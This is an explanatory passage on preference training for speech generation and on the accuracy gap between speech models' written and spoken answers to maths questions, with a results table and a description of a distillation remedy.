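Preference training for speech started later than for images. In *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found only a handful of speech studies, including two that used people's judgements of synthetic speech in training. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 project, F5R-TTS, that applied GRPO to a flow-matching speech generator. The technical obstacle was similar to the one for images, in that the generator did not supply the probabilities GRPO needs. The project obtained them by making the generator predict a mean and a variance at each step, which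 required retraining the pretrained model.

This work mostly concerns systems that read a given text aloud. A voice assistant also has to generate the words it speaks, and its answers can be worse when it speaks than when it writes. In *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models*, Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested two open models that alternate between producing text and sound, so each piece of sound becomes part of the context for the next words. They asked the models the same spoken mathematics questions twice, once for a written answer and once for a spoken one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Spoken-MQA, a set of 1,402 questions.

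| Model | Written answer only | Text produced while speaking | Transcript of the speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 75.3 | 32.5 | 28.7 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini after distillation | 75.2 | 58.9 | 36.2 |
| Baichuan-Audio-Instruct | 66.3 | 53.9 | 50.1 |
| Baichuan-Audio-Instruct after distillation | 69.5 | 60.1 | 53.1 |

Step-Audio-2-mini's accuracy fell by more than half when it answered in speech instead of text. The question was identical in both cases, so poor speech recognition can't explain the drop. Part of it may come from the test's limit of 4,096 tokens, which for this model covered sound as well as text and could have cut off long answers. Baichuan-Audio's limit covered only text, and its accuracy fell much less, although the two models differ in many other ways.

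Asking Step-Audio-2-mini for step-by-step reasoning widened the gap between its written and spoken accuracy. On 1,000 recorded reasoning questions, its written accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.6%, but the accuracy of the text it produced while speaking fell from 48.6% to 39.6%. Some systems, such as Qwen3-Omni, are designed to keep speech from interfering with the answer by having one component write it and another voice it.

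The remedy in the table is distillation, which uses no human preferences or rewards. The teacher is the same model answering in writing. At each word, the teacher receives the question and the text so far, without the sound, and the speaking model is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word. A second loss keeps the sound predictions close to the original model's. Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's written answers barely helped.

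Distillation improved the text much more than the speech. Afterwards, Step-Audio-2-mini's internal text was correct 58.9% of the time, but only 36.2% of its spoken answers were correct when transcribed by a speech recognizer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the text improved by 17 points and the spoken answers got slightly worse. Recognition errors could explain some of the gap, but the two figures were within four points of each other before training.

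A reward model that scored only the text would therefore reward many answers that the listener never heard correctly. Preference training for voice assistants would need people, or a reliable model, to judge the recordings. These tests score mathematics answers, so they don't measure how well a speaking model follows instructions such as "answer in two sentences".
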